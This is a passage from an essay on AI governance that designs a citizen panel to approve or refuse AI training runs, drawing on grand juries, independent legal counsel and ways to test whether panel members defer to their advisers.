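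The agreed facts need the most care, because a panel will stop thinking about anything both teams accept. Suppose both teams agree that the developer ran 400 tests. The panel can probably rely on that number if the opposing team counted the records, but if the team copied it from the safety case, the panel has only the developer's word.

Steps four to seven might take six of the ten days, leaving two for reading and two for the discussion and vote. The schedule is tight, but a panel could shorten the hearing for a run with few disputed points.

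### False balance, unequal skill and missing opponents

Equal time can make a 95-to-5 split among specialists look like an even one. Kovera's jurors made roughly this mistake when they took two opposing experts as evidence that the field had no consensus. The statement of agreed facts could reduce the problem by including how specialists divide on each disputed point, where they have been surveyed. Experts often disagree about what a new model will do, so equal time is most misleading on settled technical questions, such as whether a standard method of encryption is secure.

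The opposing team could also have the right to concede. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could agree with a solution, which made its disagreement more informative. By Goldman's test, a team that objects to every run gives the panel no information by objecting, although its reasons may still be good. But a team that can concede may be tempted to do so early to finish sooner. Before accepting a concession, the panel could require the team to list the records it examined.

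Equal budgets don't guarantee equally skilled presenters. A large AI company can send people who have spent years explaining its work and pay for their preparation outside the hearing budget. Length limits and a ban on unexplained jargon would remove some of the advantage that Liu and colleagues measured. A stronger measure would be to keep a pool of trained presenters and draw lots to decide which of them argues for each side. Developers would dislike having a stranger present their case, but their engineers could still testify and answer questions.

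The hardest problem may be finding an opponent. A developer could make a fortune from a run that might harm millions of people who don't know it is being planned. A rival company would have the money and expertise to oppose the run, but if it also wanted a lenient precedent, the two companies' interests wouldn't be opposed and the result from Milgrom and Roberts wouldn't apply.

A levy on developers could pay for a permanent opposing team. At $2 million a run and 20 runs a year, the team would cost $40 million a year. If approval is worth $500 million to a developer, the levy would take 0.4 percent of that. The independent body that appoints the secretary could also appoint the team. It could bar members from joining an AI developer for two years after they leave, though this would probably put off some of the best candidates.

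The budget of the team paid to argue against training runs shouldn't depend on how many applications arrive. Otherwise the team would lose money whenever developers proposed fewer runs.

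## Counsel who work only for the panel

Two opposing teams could tell the nine citizens a great deal about a training run, but neither would work for them. The citizens might still want someone to tell them whether they can demand a missing document, or whether an engineer has really answered their question. The US federal grand jury is probably the closest existing example of citizens who hold a veto without that kind of help.

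### A veto with one briefer

A federal prosecutor who wants to charge someone with a felony usually has to persuade a grand jury first. The jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who may serve for 18 months. At least 12 of them must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. As Salky explains in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One* (2026), a report for an association of defence lawyers, only the prosecutor presents evidence, and neither judges nor defence lawyers take part. The prosecutor can rely on hearsay and doesn't have to mention evidence that favours the suspect.

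The prosecutor also gives the jurors legal advice. Hoffmeister (2008), who argues that grand juries should have their own counsel, traces this arrangement to the growth of federal criminal law. When jurors began to hear complicated cases such as mail fraud, they asked for a staff. Courts mostly refused and let prosecutors help them instead. Hoffmeister cites one prosecutor who boasted of indicting 15 people in 45 minutes.

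Grand juries very rarely refuse to indict. People often cite 11 refusals in 162,000 federal cases in 2010. The 11 comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Justice Statistics, 2010* (2013), which lists prosecutors' reasons for not pursuing cases. The 162,000 seems to be the 193,021 suspects whose matters closed that year minus the 30,670 whom prosecutors declined to charge. But that total includes about 69,000 suspects whose cases magistrate judges disposed of, mostly immigration cases, which don't belong in the comparison. Prosecutors took the other 93,400 or so suspects to district court, so the rate was about one refusal in 8,500, not one in 15,000. Some of those defendants would have waived their right to a grand jury, so the true rate was probably a little higher.

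The 11 is probably too low as well. According to Salky, the official count included only refusals after which prosecutors brought no charges. If prosecutors went on to persuade a second grand jury, the first refusal didn't count.

Refusals were similarly rare in other years. The highest count in the last decade of official data was 23 in 2007, against 68,413 cases begun, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). In 2016, the last year with official figures, there were six, against 69,451 felony defendants, according to The Pulse of NH's *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents*.

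### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

Salky found 13 federal cases in the year to 20 January 2026 in which a grand jury had rejected at least one charge. Six involved alleged assaults on federal officers or interference with them, including the case of a man accused of throwing a sandwich at a border agent. Two involved prominent opponents of President Trump, the New York attorney general Letitia James and the former FBI director James Comey. In another, prosecutors in Washington failed three times to indict a protester.

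Just Security's *Zero Evidence* lists at least 18 refusals by grand juries to indict, up to the summer of 2026. Early in 2026, a Washington grand jury declined to indict Democratic lawmakers over a video that urged troops to reject unlawful orders. In October, another refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against Trump (Richer and Tucker, *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*, 2026).

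Nobody knows how many refusals there have been, because courts don't have to publish them. All 13 of Salky's cases came from three of the 94 federal districts, although the *Los Angeles Times* had reported several refusals in a fourth. Federal courts in Washington and Chicago now require prosecutors to tell a judge about every refusal, and the watchdog group CREW has asked for a national rule.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

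If jurors refuse one case in 10,000, that rate alone doesn't show whether they caught the only weak case or missed 99 of 100 weak cases.

Prosecutors have good reason to drop weak cases before a grand jury sees them. Courts convicted about 94 percent of the felony defendants whose cases ended in 2010, but nearly all of them pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the evidence against them. Trial juries did not convict 297 of the 2,355 felony defendants they tried, or about 13 percent. Those results don't show that the grand juries were wrong to indict, because a case can establish probable cause and still leave reasonable doubt.

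Hoffmeister's more worrying example is from the early to mid 1970s, when a division of the Justice Department indicted more than 400 supposed dissidents. Fewer than 15 percent were convicted, though he accepts that nobody can say how many of the indictments were unwarranted.

The recent refusals help a little to separate the explanations. The standard of proof and the one-sided procedure didn't change in 2025, so they can't explain why refusals seem to have increased. Hockeimer and Gershel (2026), in *Grand Juries*, point to reports that the Justice Department had weakened its internal vetting of politically sensitive cases. If they are right, refusals used to be rare in large part because prosecutors chose cases carefully, and jurors can refuse when worse cases reach them.

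The jurors' politics may also have mattered, since about 90 percent of Washington's voters chose Trump's opponent in 2024. But when prosecutors tried the sandwich thrower and the protester on lesser charges, trial juries that heard both sides acquitted them. The trial jurors came from the same city, so the acquittals are only modest evidence that the grand juries had judged the cases well.

Grand jurors in the political cases had probably also seen the news, so they didn't depend entirely on the prosecutor. Keyholders would rarely have any outside knowledge of a training run. They would also need a much higher standard than probable cause, such as the 95 percent certainty in the earlier example, so a low standard couldn't explain why a panel approved everything.

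A grand jury's refusal isn't always final, either. In one of Salky's cases, a second grand jury approved a gun charge that the first had rejected. If a developer could take a bad run to a new panel after every refusal, and each panel had a 20 percent chance of approving it, the developer would have a 49 percent chance of approval within three attempts. A repeat application should therefore go back to the panel that refused it, or at least include that panel's reasons for refusing when it goes to a new one.

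### Hawaii's grand jury counsel

Several legal systems give decision makers an adviser or outside lawyer who is independent of the party seeking a particular result. The four examples below differ mainly in how much the lawyer can see and whom the lawyer can talk to.

| Post | Who appoints | What they may see | Whom they may speak to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury counsel, Hawaii | The state's chief justice | Any session they attend | The jurors, on questions of law |
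| Magistrates' legal adviser, England and Wales | The courts service employs them; the Lord Chief Justice authorises them to advise | The whole hearing | The magistrates, the parties and witnesses |
| Outside adviser, US surveillance court | The judges, from a pool they have chosen | Material the court considers relevant | The court and government lawyers, but not the target |
| Special advocate, UK | The Attorney General, a government minister | The open and secret evidence in the case | The court and both sides, but the excluded person only with permission after seeing secret evidence |

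Hawaii's grand jury counsel is the most direct answer to the problem of a grand jury with only one briefer. In 1978, voters added the *Grand Jury Counsel* section to the Hawaii Constitution, which requires grand juries to have an independent lawyer who is not a public employee. The convention that proposed it saw a conflict in having the same person ask jurors for an indictment and advise them on the law.

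Under the Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Grand Jury* (1980), counsel serve for one year and can't serve consecutive terms. They earn the same daily rate as part-time district judges. Jurors can call them in during deliberations, but every exchange must be recorded verbatim. Counsel can answer only questions of law and can't question witnesses. They don't have to attend the hearing, though the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grand jury counsel; duties* (1980) requires them to stay in or near the building.

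Most evidence of the effect comes from Hoffmeister's survey of former counsel. Everyone who replied thought he had helped the jurors. Counsel received few questions, but one said his presence seemed to "clean up" the prosecutor's questions and the police witness's answers. Another recalled that new jurors sided with the prosecutor because they had no idea what to do. These advisers were assessing their own usefulness, and the survey didn't compare indictments with and without counsel. Still, the survey suggests that counsel should sit through the hearing, as Hoffmeister recommends.

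Independent counsel can also mislead a jury. In August 2026 a Hawaii appeals court upheld the dismissal of an assault indictment because of misconduct by grand jury counsel. *State v. Hawkes* (Hiraoka, 2026) explains that "misconduct" includes innocent mistakes, such as misstating the law. A judge can dismiss an indictment if the mistake tended to push jurors towards a decision that reasonable jurors would not have made on the evidence. Prosecutors can then seek a new indictment.

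### Advisers to lay magistrates

Most magistrates in England and Wales are unpaid volunteers who don't need a law degree. They usually sit in threes and can convict people and send them to prison. A qualified lawyer sits with them throughout the hearing and must give them any legal advice they need, even if they don't ask for it. A lawyer with the same duty would suit keyholders, who may not know enough to ask whether they can attach a condition or call another witness.

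The adviser can question a witness to clarify an answer and remind the magistrates of the evidence, but mustn't help them decide the facts. When magistrates ask for advice in private during their deliberations, the adviser should repeat the substance in open court so that the prosecution and defence can correct it. Higher courts have quashed convictions where the adviser, formerly called a clerk, appeared to have joined in the decision.

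Lay magistrates always have a legal adviser, so it is hard to tell how much the advisers change verdicts. Comparing the magistrates with professional judges wouldn't help much, because the judges also differ in training and experience. But the arrangement has handled huge numbers of routine cases, which is good evidence that lay people can work with a permanent legal adviser. It is weaker evidence about technical advice, because magistrates mostly judge matters such as whether a witness is telling the truth, which they can do without an expert.

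### Lawyers who can see secret evidence

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out certain secret surveillance, and it generally hears only from the government. By the usual count, it refused 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That count doesn't show how often applications changed during the court's review. When the court kept track for three months in 2013, 24.4 percent of the matters it handled changed substantially after its questions or other action.

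Since 2015 the court has had a pool of outside lawyers and technical experts with security clearance. A judge who faces a new or significant legal question is supposed to appoint one, unless the judge decides it isn't appropriate. The judges don't always follow the advice. In 2015 one rejected an outside adviser's objections to the FBI's rules for searching data collected under a foreign surveillance programme. In 2018, after hearing from outside advisers, the court found some of the FBI's search procedures inadequate. An appeals court largely agreed, and the FBI had to start recording its reasons for certain searches.

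These judges are experienced lawyers, so they can weigh a legal argument far better than nine newcomers could weigh a claim about AI training. The scheme also fails when the court doesn't appoint an adviser. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Trump's campaign, without appointing anyone to argue the other side. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An outside adviser might not have found them, because advisers see only what the court gives them and the FBI had left important facts out of the file.

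British special advocates represent people whom a court has excluded from part of a hearing because the evidence is secret, such as a man the government wants to deport as a terrorist. This makes them closer to an opposing team than to the judge's own counsel. They can challenge the secret evidence and argue that the government should disclose more of it.

Once a special advocate has seen the secret evidence, though, he can't discuss the case with the excluded man unless the court allows it. The government would learn of the request, which discourages advocates from making one. Suppose the secret evidence places the man at a meeting in Paris one day. The man may have an alibi, but the advocate can't ask him about that day. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects placed under restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give their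 advocates useful instructions.

Special advocates have had some success. In 2006, one working on two deportation cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport. Neither excluded man could have found this out, and an advocate who had seen only one case would probably have missed it too.

### A post for the keyholder panel

The nine citizens would need at least one lawyer and one technical adviser. The lawyer would tell them what they can demand, what each possible vote would do, and whether a condition is enforceable. The technical adviser would explain the file and help them plan questions and tests. An evaluator inside the developer might already be looking for hidden facts, but the members would need help understanding the evaluator's report and noticing what it didn't cover.

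The panel should choose these advisers, but members with ten days couldn't run a recruitment process. The independent body that appoints the secretary could keep a list of qualified people who have no financial ties to AI developers. When a post opened, the sitting members could interview three people from the list and pick one, though members who joined later would have advisers they hadn't chosen.

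Only the panel should be able to remove its counsel. In Hawaii the chief justice has that power, which is reasonably safe because the chief justice doesn't seek indictments. For training runs, a ministry or secretariat with the same power could remove an adviser who kept finding problems. Letting the panel dismiss the whole secretariat would be too disruptive, but losing one adviser would matter less if a replacement was ready. Dismissing an adviser could require six of the nine votes. Except in cases of misconduct, the dismissal could take effect after the current decision, so that a majority in favour of a run couldn't silence an adviser who had doubts.

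Security clearance could undermine this protection. If a government agency could withdraw an adviser's clearance without giving a reason, it could in effect dismiss the adviser. A judge should be able to review the withdrawal, and the panel should choose the replacement from people who already have clearance.

With clearance, counsel should be able to read everything the developer shows the panel's evaluator and speak to all nine members in private, at any time, without telling the secretariat. Some material may be too dangerous for the members to see. The rule for special advocates shows the harm in making counsel stop talking to the members about the case once they have read such material. Counsel could instead tell the members which of the developer's claims depended on the hidden material and whether it supported those claims.

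The budget should be fixed in advance and out of the secretariat's control. If counsel and their staff cost $2 million a year and the panel spends an average of $400,000 per run on tests, the total for 20 runs a year would be $10 million, or $500,000 a run. That's a quarter of the earlier estimate for a team paid to oppose each run.

Counsel's power to commission tests could be more useful than their advice. Suppose the members think there's a 10 percent chance that a run has a serious hidden flaw. They should refuse, because they are only 90 percent sure that the run is good and they need to be 95 percent sure. Now suppose counsel can order a test that finds 80 percent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.92) and the members can sign, so here the test helps an honest developer as well as the panel.

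Many tests would take longer than ten days. Counsel should therefore get the file several weeks before the members do and be able to order the first tests on their own. The panel could pause its deadline for later tests. The tests would have to use the developer's security systems, its previous model or smaller trial versions of the new one.

### When members defer to their own counsel

One objection is that members might start following their counsel instead of the secretariat. Hoffmeister discusses the same worry about grand jurors, who might come to depend on their new adviser instead of the prosecutor. He thinks the prosecutor would act as a counterweight, and that deferring to a neutral adviser would be no worse than a trial jury deferring to the judge.

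He is right that a neutral adviser is safer to follow than one who wants a particular result. But deference can make the decision worse even when counsel are better judges than the members. In the earlier example, nine members who were each wrong about 20 percent of bad runs approved only about 2 percent of them when they judged independently. If they all followed counsel who were wrong about 10 percent of bad runs, the panel would approve that 10 percent.

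Real members would share a briefing, which raised the figure to about 12 percent, so following good counsel would be slightly better than having none. But sharing a briefing would also make corruption easier, because a developer that wanted five signatures would need to win over only one person.

Having two technical advisers would help if they made different mistakes. If each missed 10 percent of bad runs independently, both would miss only 1 percent. If half of each adviser's misses were shared, perhaps because both had trained at the same company, both would miss 5 percent. A panel that refused whenever either adviser objected would also turn down more sound runs. If each adviser wrongly objected to 10 percent of sound runs, again independently, the panel would turn down 19 percent of them.

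This protection requires two advisers on the same subject. A lawyer and an engineer don't provide it, because each would be the panel's only adviser on their own subject. Both advisers on a subject should write down their views before they talk to each other. When they disagree, the members still have to choose between experts, but at least they know which point to examine. It would probably be enough to have a second technical adviser on call for any run where three members asked for one.

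Fixed terms for advisers would help more against capture than against deference. An adviser who can't be reappointed has less reason to please anyone, but panel members who serve for a few months would still be newcomers when they met an adviser, however long the adviser's term was. Very short terms also waste experience. Some of Hawaii's counsel felt unprepared at first, and one compiled a binder of cases and notes for his successors. The special advocate who caught the passport contradiction could do so only because he had worked on both cases. A single term of about three years, with advisers leaving at different times, seems a better compromise than Hawaii's one year. Banning advisers from working for developers afterwards would remove another reason to please developers.

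Counsel could also be limited to suggesting questions. Some of Hawaii's counsel did this when jurors asked them about facts, telling the jurors to question the witnesses further. Suppose a member asks whether the developer's security is good enough. Counsel could suggest asking who designed the security test, how long it lasted and what the testers weren't allowed to try. Before the developer replies, counsel could add that a test of less than a week would be a bad sign. The member would then hear the answer from the developer and have some way to judge it.

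This approach probably does the most to keep the decision with the members, but counsel could still steer them. An adviser who suggested six questions about theft and none about biological weapons would set the agenda. Tired or confused members would also ask what counsel would do in their place, much as Irish assembly members asked their experts what to recommend. Counsel should decline to say how they would vote. But they have to answer questions about the law, because a member who asks whether she can refuse without giving a reason needs a yes or a no.

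Publishing the advice after a delay, perhaps a year, would let other specialists look for mistakes and patterns. Knowing this, counsel might take more care, though they might also hedge everything or give their real opinions only in private. Hawaii's verbatim record makes it harder to give advice privately, at least during the proceedings. Some passages would have to stay secret for longer, and the independent appointing body could decide which ones, so that neither counsel nor the developer could hide an embarrassing mistake.

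Delayed publication can't help the members who relied on bad advice, since they would already have voted. The English practice of repeating legal advice in open court catches mistakes in time. On the day counsel advise the members, they could send both opposing teams the legal advice and any factual claims that aren't already in the file. The members' questions and doubts could stay private until after the vote, so that the developer couldn't tailor its case to undecided members.

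## Testing whether a panel decides for itself

A panel could have its own counsel, hear two opposing teams and still vote however one trusted adviser suggests. Counting how often its votes match that adviser's recommendations would not be enough to detect this, because people who study the same evidence often reach the same conclusion independently.

### Judges and juries who agree in private

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the cases in front of their juries. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of 3,576 criminal trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) made the same comparison for about 300 trials from 2000 and 2001 and found 75 percent agreement. The judges in the later study recorded their view before the verdict, and nobody told the jurors what it was. A judge's tone may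 sometimes have revealed it, but the jurors had no recommendation to follow. If a panel agreed with its secretariat three-quarters of the time, that alone would not be evidence that the panel was deferring to it.

Some of the agreement is due to chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculates that they would agree about 62 percent of the time if each convicted at its actual rate but their decisions were unrelated. Chance agreement could be even higher for keyholders. If the secretariat recommends approving 90 percent of runs and the panel approves 90 percent, they will agree on about 82 percent of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the panel chooses which runs to refuse at random.

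The disagreements are more informative. In 19 percent of trials in the later study, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and the reverse happened in 6 percent. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries need stronger evidence than judges do to convict. If most of a panel's disagreements with its secretariat were refusals of runs the secretariat would have approved, the panel would likewise seem to have a stricter standard of its own. But there is no normal rate of agreement to compare the panel's with, since the rate between judges and juries ranged from 64 percent in Washington to 89 percent in the Phoenix area.

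Agreement doesn't show that a decision is right, either, because judge and jury can make the same mistake. Spencer estimates that the juries in the later study were right in at most 87 percent of cases.

### Twenty approvals in a row

A panel that approves all 20 runs its secretariat recommends may still be quite willing to refuse one. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for drug trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. With 20 patients, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. Similarly, a panel that would refuse one recommended run in seven has about a 5 percent chance of approving 20 in a row. Bringing the limit below 1 percent would take 299 straight approvals, or about 15 years at 20 runs a year.

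Even a very long record wouldn't explain why the members agreed. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covers more than 33,000 search warrant applications in Utah, 98 percent of which judges eventually approved. The researchers had no measure of how many applications deserved approval, so they couldn't say whether that rate was too high. The low refusal rate of American grand juries is hard to interpret for the same reason.

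They did know how long the judges took. The median review lasted three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges didn't read many of the warrants carefully or in full. A panel could easily keep similar records, and a member who signed after having a 60-page file open for four minutes would need to explain why. But a fast review isn't always careless. Judges who had been criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster on average, perhaps because they knew what to look for.

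### Changing the advice but not the file

Finding out whether advice is driving the votes requires changing the advice and leaving everything else alone. Shareholders in American companies vote on executives' pay, and many get recommendations from the firm Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). *Say on Pay* (Morrison, 2026) reports that when ISS recommended voting against a pay package in 2025, support was 23 points lower across a broad group of companies and 27 points lower among the largest. That doesn't prove that ISS changed any votes, because ISS and the shareholders could have independently objected to a bad pay package.

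*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko 2016) describes a way around this problem. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at companies whose shareholder returns were below the median for their industry. Companies just below and just above the median were very similar, but 25 percent of those below got a negative recommendation, compared with 10 percent of those above. From the difference in votes, Malenko and Yao Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support by 25 percentage points. The effect was stronger at companies where more institutions held small stakes and so had less reason to do their own research.

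In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan used other methods and estimated that ISS shifts only 6 to 10 percent of votes. They attribute much of its influence to the information it gathers for clients. Shareholders who use that information may depend on ISS without deferring to it.

An independent body could test keyholders without waiting for an accident by setting up shadow panels, which are test groups that get the same kind of case as the real panel. The legal scholar Cheryl Thomas did something similar with English juries. As Counsel's *Exposing the myth* explains, real jurors at court watched a filmed case that was identical for every jury except for the defendant's race. REF's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials*, from a UK assessment of university research, reports that 68 juries took part.

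Shadow panels would allow two measurements. The first, called following, is how much the approval rate changes when the advice is reversed and the file stays the same. The second, called discrimination, is how much the rate changes when a flawed file replaces a sound one and the advice stays the same. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between how often people take an AI's advice over their own view and how well they tell its good advice from its bad. Two people could each accept half of the AI's suggestions, but one would do much better if the suggestions they accepted were the good ones.

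### Forty shadow panels

Suppose 40 shadow panels of nine people each consider one proposed run. Half get a sound file. The other half get the same file with one serious flaw added, for example a security test that left out the contractors who can copy the model. Within each half, ten panels receive advice to approve and ten receive advice to refuse. These are the (invented) numbers of panels that approve:

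| | Advice to approve | Advice to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sound file | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Flawed file | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Changing the advice from favorable to unfavorable lowers the approval rate from 0.9 to 0.2 for the sound file and from 0.8 to 0.1 for the flawed one, so the score for following advice is 0.7. Adding the flaw lowers the rate by 0.1 under either kind of advice, so the score for discrimination is 0.1. If the drops differed between the two files or the two kinds of advice, the researchers could average them. The panels seem to defer heavily to the adviser, since eight of ten approved a flawed run when the adviser favored it and only two of ten approved a sound run when the adviser opposed it.

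Panels that judged the file for themselves would have low following and high discrimination. Low following alone is not enough to show that a panel is thinking for itself. If both measures were near zero, the panels would be ignoring the file as well as the advice, perhaps because the members had arrived determined to approve everything.

High following could also be reasonable if the members had no way to see the flaw. To check this, the researchers could give the two files to another 20 panels without a recommendation. Suppose eight of ten panels approve the sound file and three of ten approve the flawed one. Discrimination is then 0.5 without advice and 0.1 with it, so the members can spot the flaw but defer to the adviser once they have a recommendation. If eight of ten panels approve each file, the members can't see the flaw even without advice. They depend on the adviser, and they need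 better evidence or a technical adviser of their own more than encouragement to think independently.

The two versions of the advice should cite the same facts and differ only in what they recommend. If the advice to refuse comes with new arguments, some members may change their votes because the arguments are good, as some of the Yale students may have done.

### How much forty panels can show

Different groups can easily reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In Willmott and Boduszek's *Rape on trial*, ten mock juries watched the same filmed trial, and five convicted and five acquitted. A test with one panel in each condition would therefore show almost nothing about the effect of the conditions.

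With ten panels in each condition, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.92 for following and −0.12 to 0.32 for discrimination. The test would show that the advice had a large effect, but not whether the members noticed the flaw. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 would take about 48 panels in each condition, or more than 1,700 people.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* had the same difficulty. It used 64 mock juries with 969 participants to test the effects of jury size, voting rules and the number of available verdicts. None of these made a statistically significant difference to the juries' verdicts, but all three affected which verdicts individual jurors favoured.

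Shadow panels could also record each member's private vote before the discussion. Forty panels would provide 90 such votes in each condition, enough to reduce the margin of error to about 0.1. These votes would show how individuals respond to advice, but discussion might then correct their mistakes or make them worse. The shadow panels should copy the real panel's size and voting rule, since the Scottish jurors changed their minds less often on juries of 15 than on juries of 12.

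### Voting before and after the advice

Reversing the advice to the real panel would mean lying to it about a real run, but the secretariat could delay its recommendation. Members would read the file, vote privately, see the recommendation and vote again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who received advice from AI, 20 of which used a design like this, with two or more steps.

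Raees and Papangelis point out that counting how many people switch isn't enough, because good advice should move people from a wrong answer to a right one. The researcher also has to know the right answer, which is possible in a practice case but rarely for a real training run. On the real panel, a large shift would be a reason to ask questions. If six members would refuse before seeing the recommendation and eight sign an hour after seeing it, they may have deferred, or the secretariat may have pointed out a page they had missed.

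The first vote could also change how members behave. It might make them think harder, or they might stick to it out of pride.

A coin toss would avoid both problems. For each run, the secretariat would write down its recommendation, and a coin toss would determine whether the panel saw it before or after voting. If the panel agreed with the secretariat more often when it saw the recommendation first, the advice would be having an effect. This test involves no deception, but it would take years to produce clear results. Suppose the panel agrees with all ten recommendations that it sees before voting and seven of the ten that it sees afterwards. If the timing made no difference, there would still be about an 11 percent chance that all three disagreements fell among the runs where the panel voted first. The test would also fail if the briefing made the secretariat's opinion obvious.

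### Planted errors

Another way to test a panel is to put a mistake in its briefing and see whether anyone finds it. Forensic laboratories do something similar. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory slipped 973 test samples into its ordinary work between 2015 and 2018. A separate quality division invented names and offences and copied police packaging. Analysts recognised only 51 of the samples as tests.

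The disguise matters because people may take more care when they know someone is testing them. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

An independent body could test a keyholder panel by changing a detail in a real briefing. For example, it might change the length of a security test from two days to two weeks in the summary, but leave the correct figure in the developer's report in the appendix. The members would record a provisional vote, hear about the error and then cast their real votes. A fake application wouldn't work, because the members would soon find out that the company hadn't applied.

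If there were one error per run over 20 runs, a panel that caught 12 would have a catch rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. The test would measure how carefully members compared the briefing with the file, but not whether they would notice a missing fact.

Deceiving people who are making a real decision is hard to justify, even for a few days. A member might build her whole argument on the false detail, or later dismiss a real mistake as another test. The staff could also claim that a real mistake was planted. To prevent that, the independent body could seal a description of each planted error before the briefing begins.

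Members should learn when they join that briefings may contain planted errors, though the warning would make them more alert than usual. It would probably be better to plant most errors in practice cases and shadow panels, whose members can agree to the deception in advance and hear the details afterwards.

### Reasons and rival briefings

Members' written reasons can reveal more than their votes about whether they decided for themselves, especially if members write them before the discussion and say what would have changed their vote. A member who writes "the security is adequate" may be repeating the briefing, but one who writes "I would refuse if the contractors could still copy the files" has at least connected a fact to the decision. Graders who don't know who wrote the answers could compare them with the briefing. A fluent writer who deferred to the briefing may still invent good reasons,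 and a thoughtful member may write badly, so the answers are better for finding problems than for ranking members.

These checks would reveal little about the secretariat's choice of 60 pages from the developer's 2,000. To test that choice, two teams could independently write neutral briefings from the same 2,000 pages, and each could present its briefing to a separate set of ten shadow panels. If nine panels approved after one briefing and four after the other, the choice of briefer would seem to matter a lot, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 to 86 percentage points. Similar results would be less informative, because both teams might have left out the same important page.

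### Cost, secrecy and preparing for the test

Forty panels of nine people, each meeting for ten days, would need 3,600 days of members' time. At $200 a day, that would cost $720,000 before staff and rooms. A two-day version would cost $144,000, but members with less time would probably rely more on the advice, so the test could overstate how much the real panel defers to it.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Even if each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of 360 people would leak it is about 97 percent. The shadow panels would have to use invented files, or old ones whose secrets no longer mattered. Old files are more realistic, but the organisers would need to change the names so that members couldn't look up what happened.

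Members of a shadow panel would also know that no real run depended on their votes, so they might read less carefully. Scottish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths* cites research that casts serious doubt on whether mock juries reflect the attitudes of real jurors. The closest substitutes for keyholders would be former panel members and reserves picked in the same lottery.

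If the secretariat knew a test was coming, it could prepare an unusually balanced briefing. The independent body should therefore pick recordings of past briefings at random and run the tests without the secretariat's help. The secretariat could then prepare for a test only by making every briefing balanced.

### Asking members whether they felt pressure

A survey is much cheaper than a shadow panel, and it can reveal problems that votes don't. Members might report that a facilitator hurried them, that a witness belittled their questions or that they were afraid to refuse. If several members made the same complaint about one person, the independent body would know whom to investigate.

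Panel members can report only the pressure they notice. A member who trusts the secretariat may follow every recommendation and feel completely free. Another may feel a lot of pressure after arguing with it for a week, yet still make up her own mind. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that people can give high trust ratings to a system that agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

Members may also hold back if they think the staff could recognise their answers, which would be easy in a group of nine. The independent body could survey members after their terms end and publish only the combined results for several panels. It should still follow up a serious complaint from a single member straight away if that member agrees.
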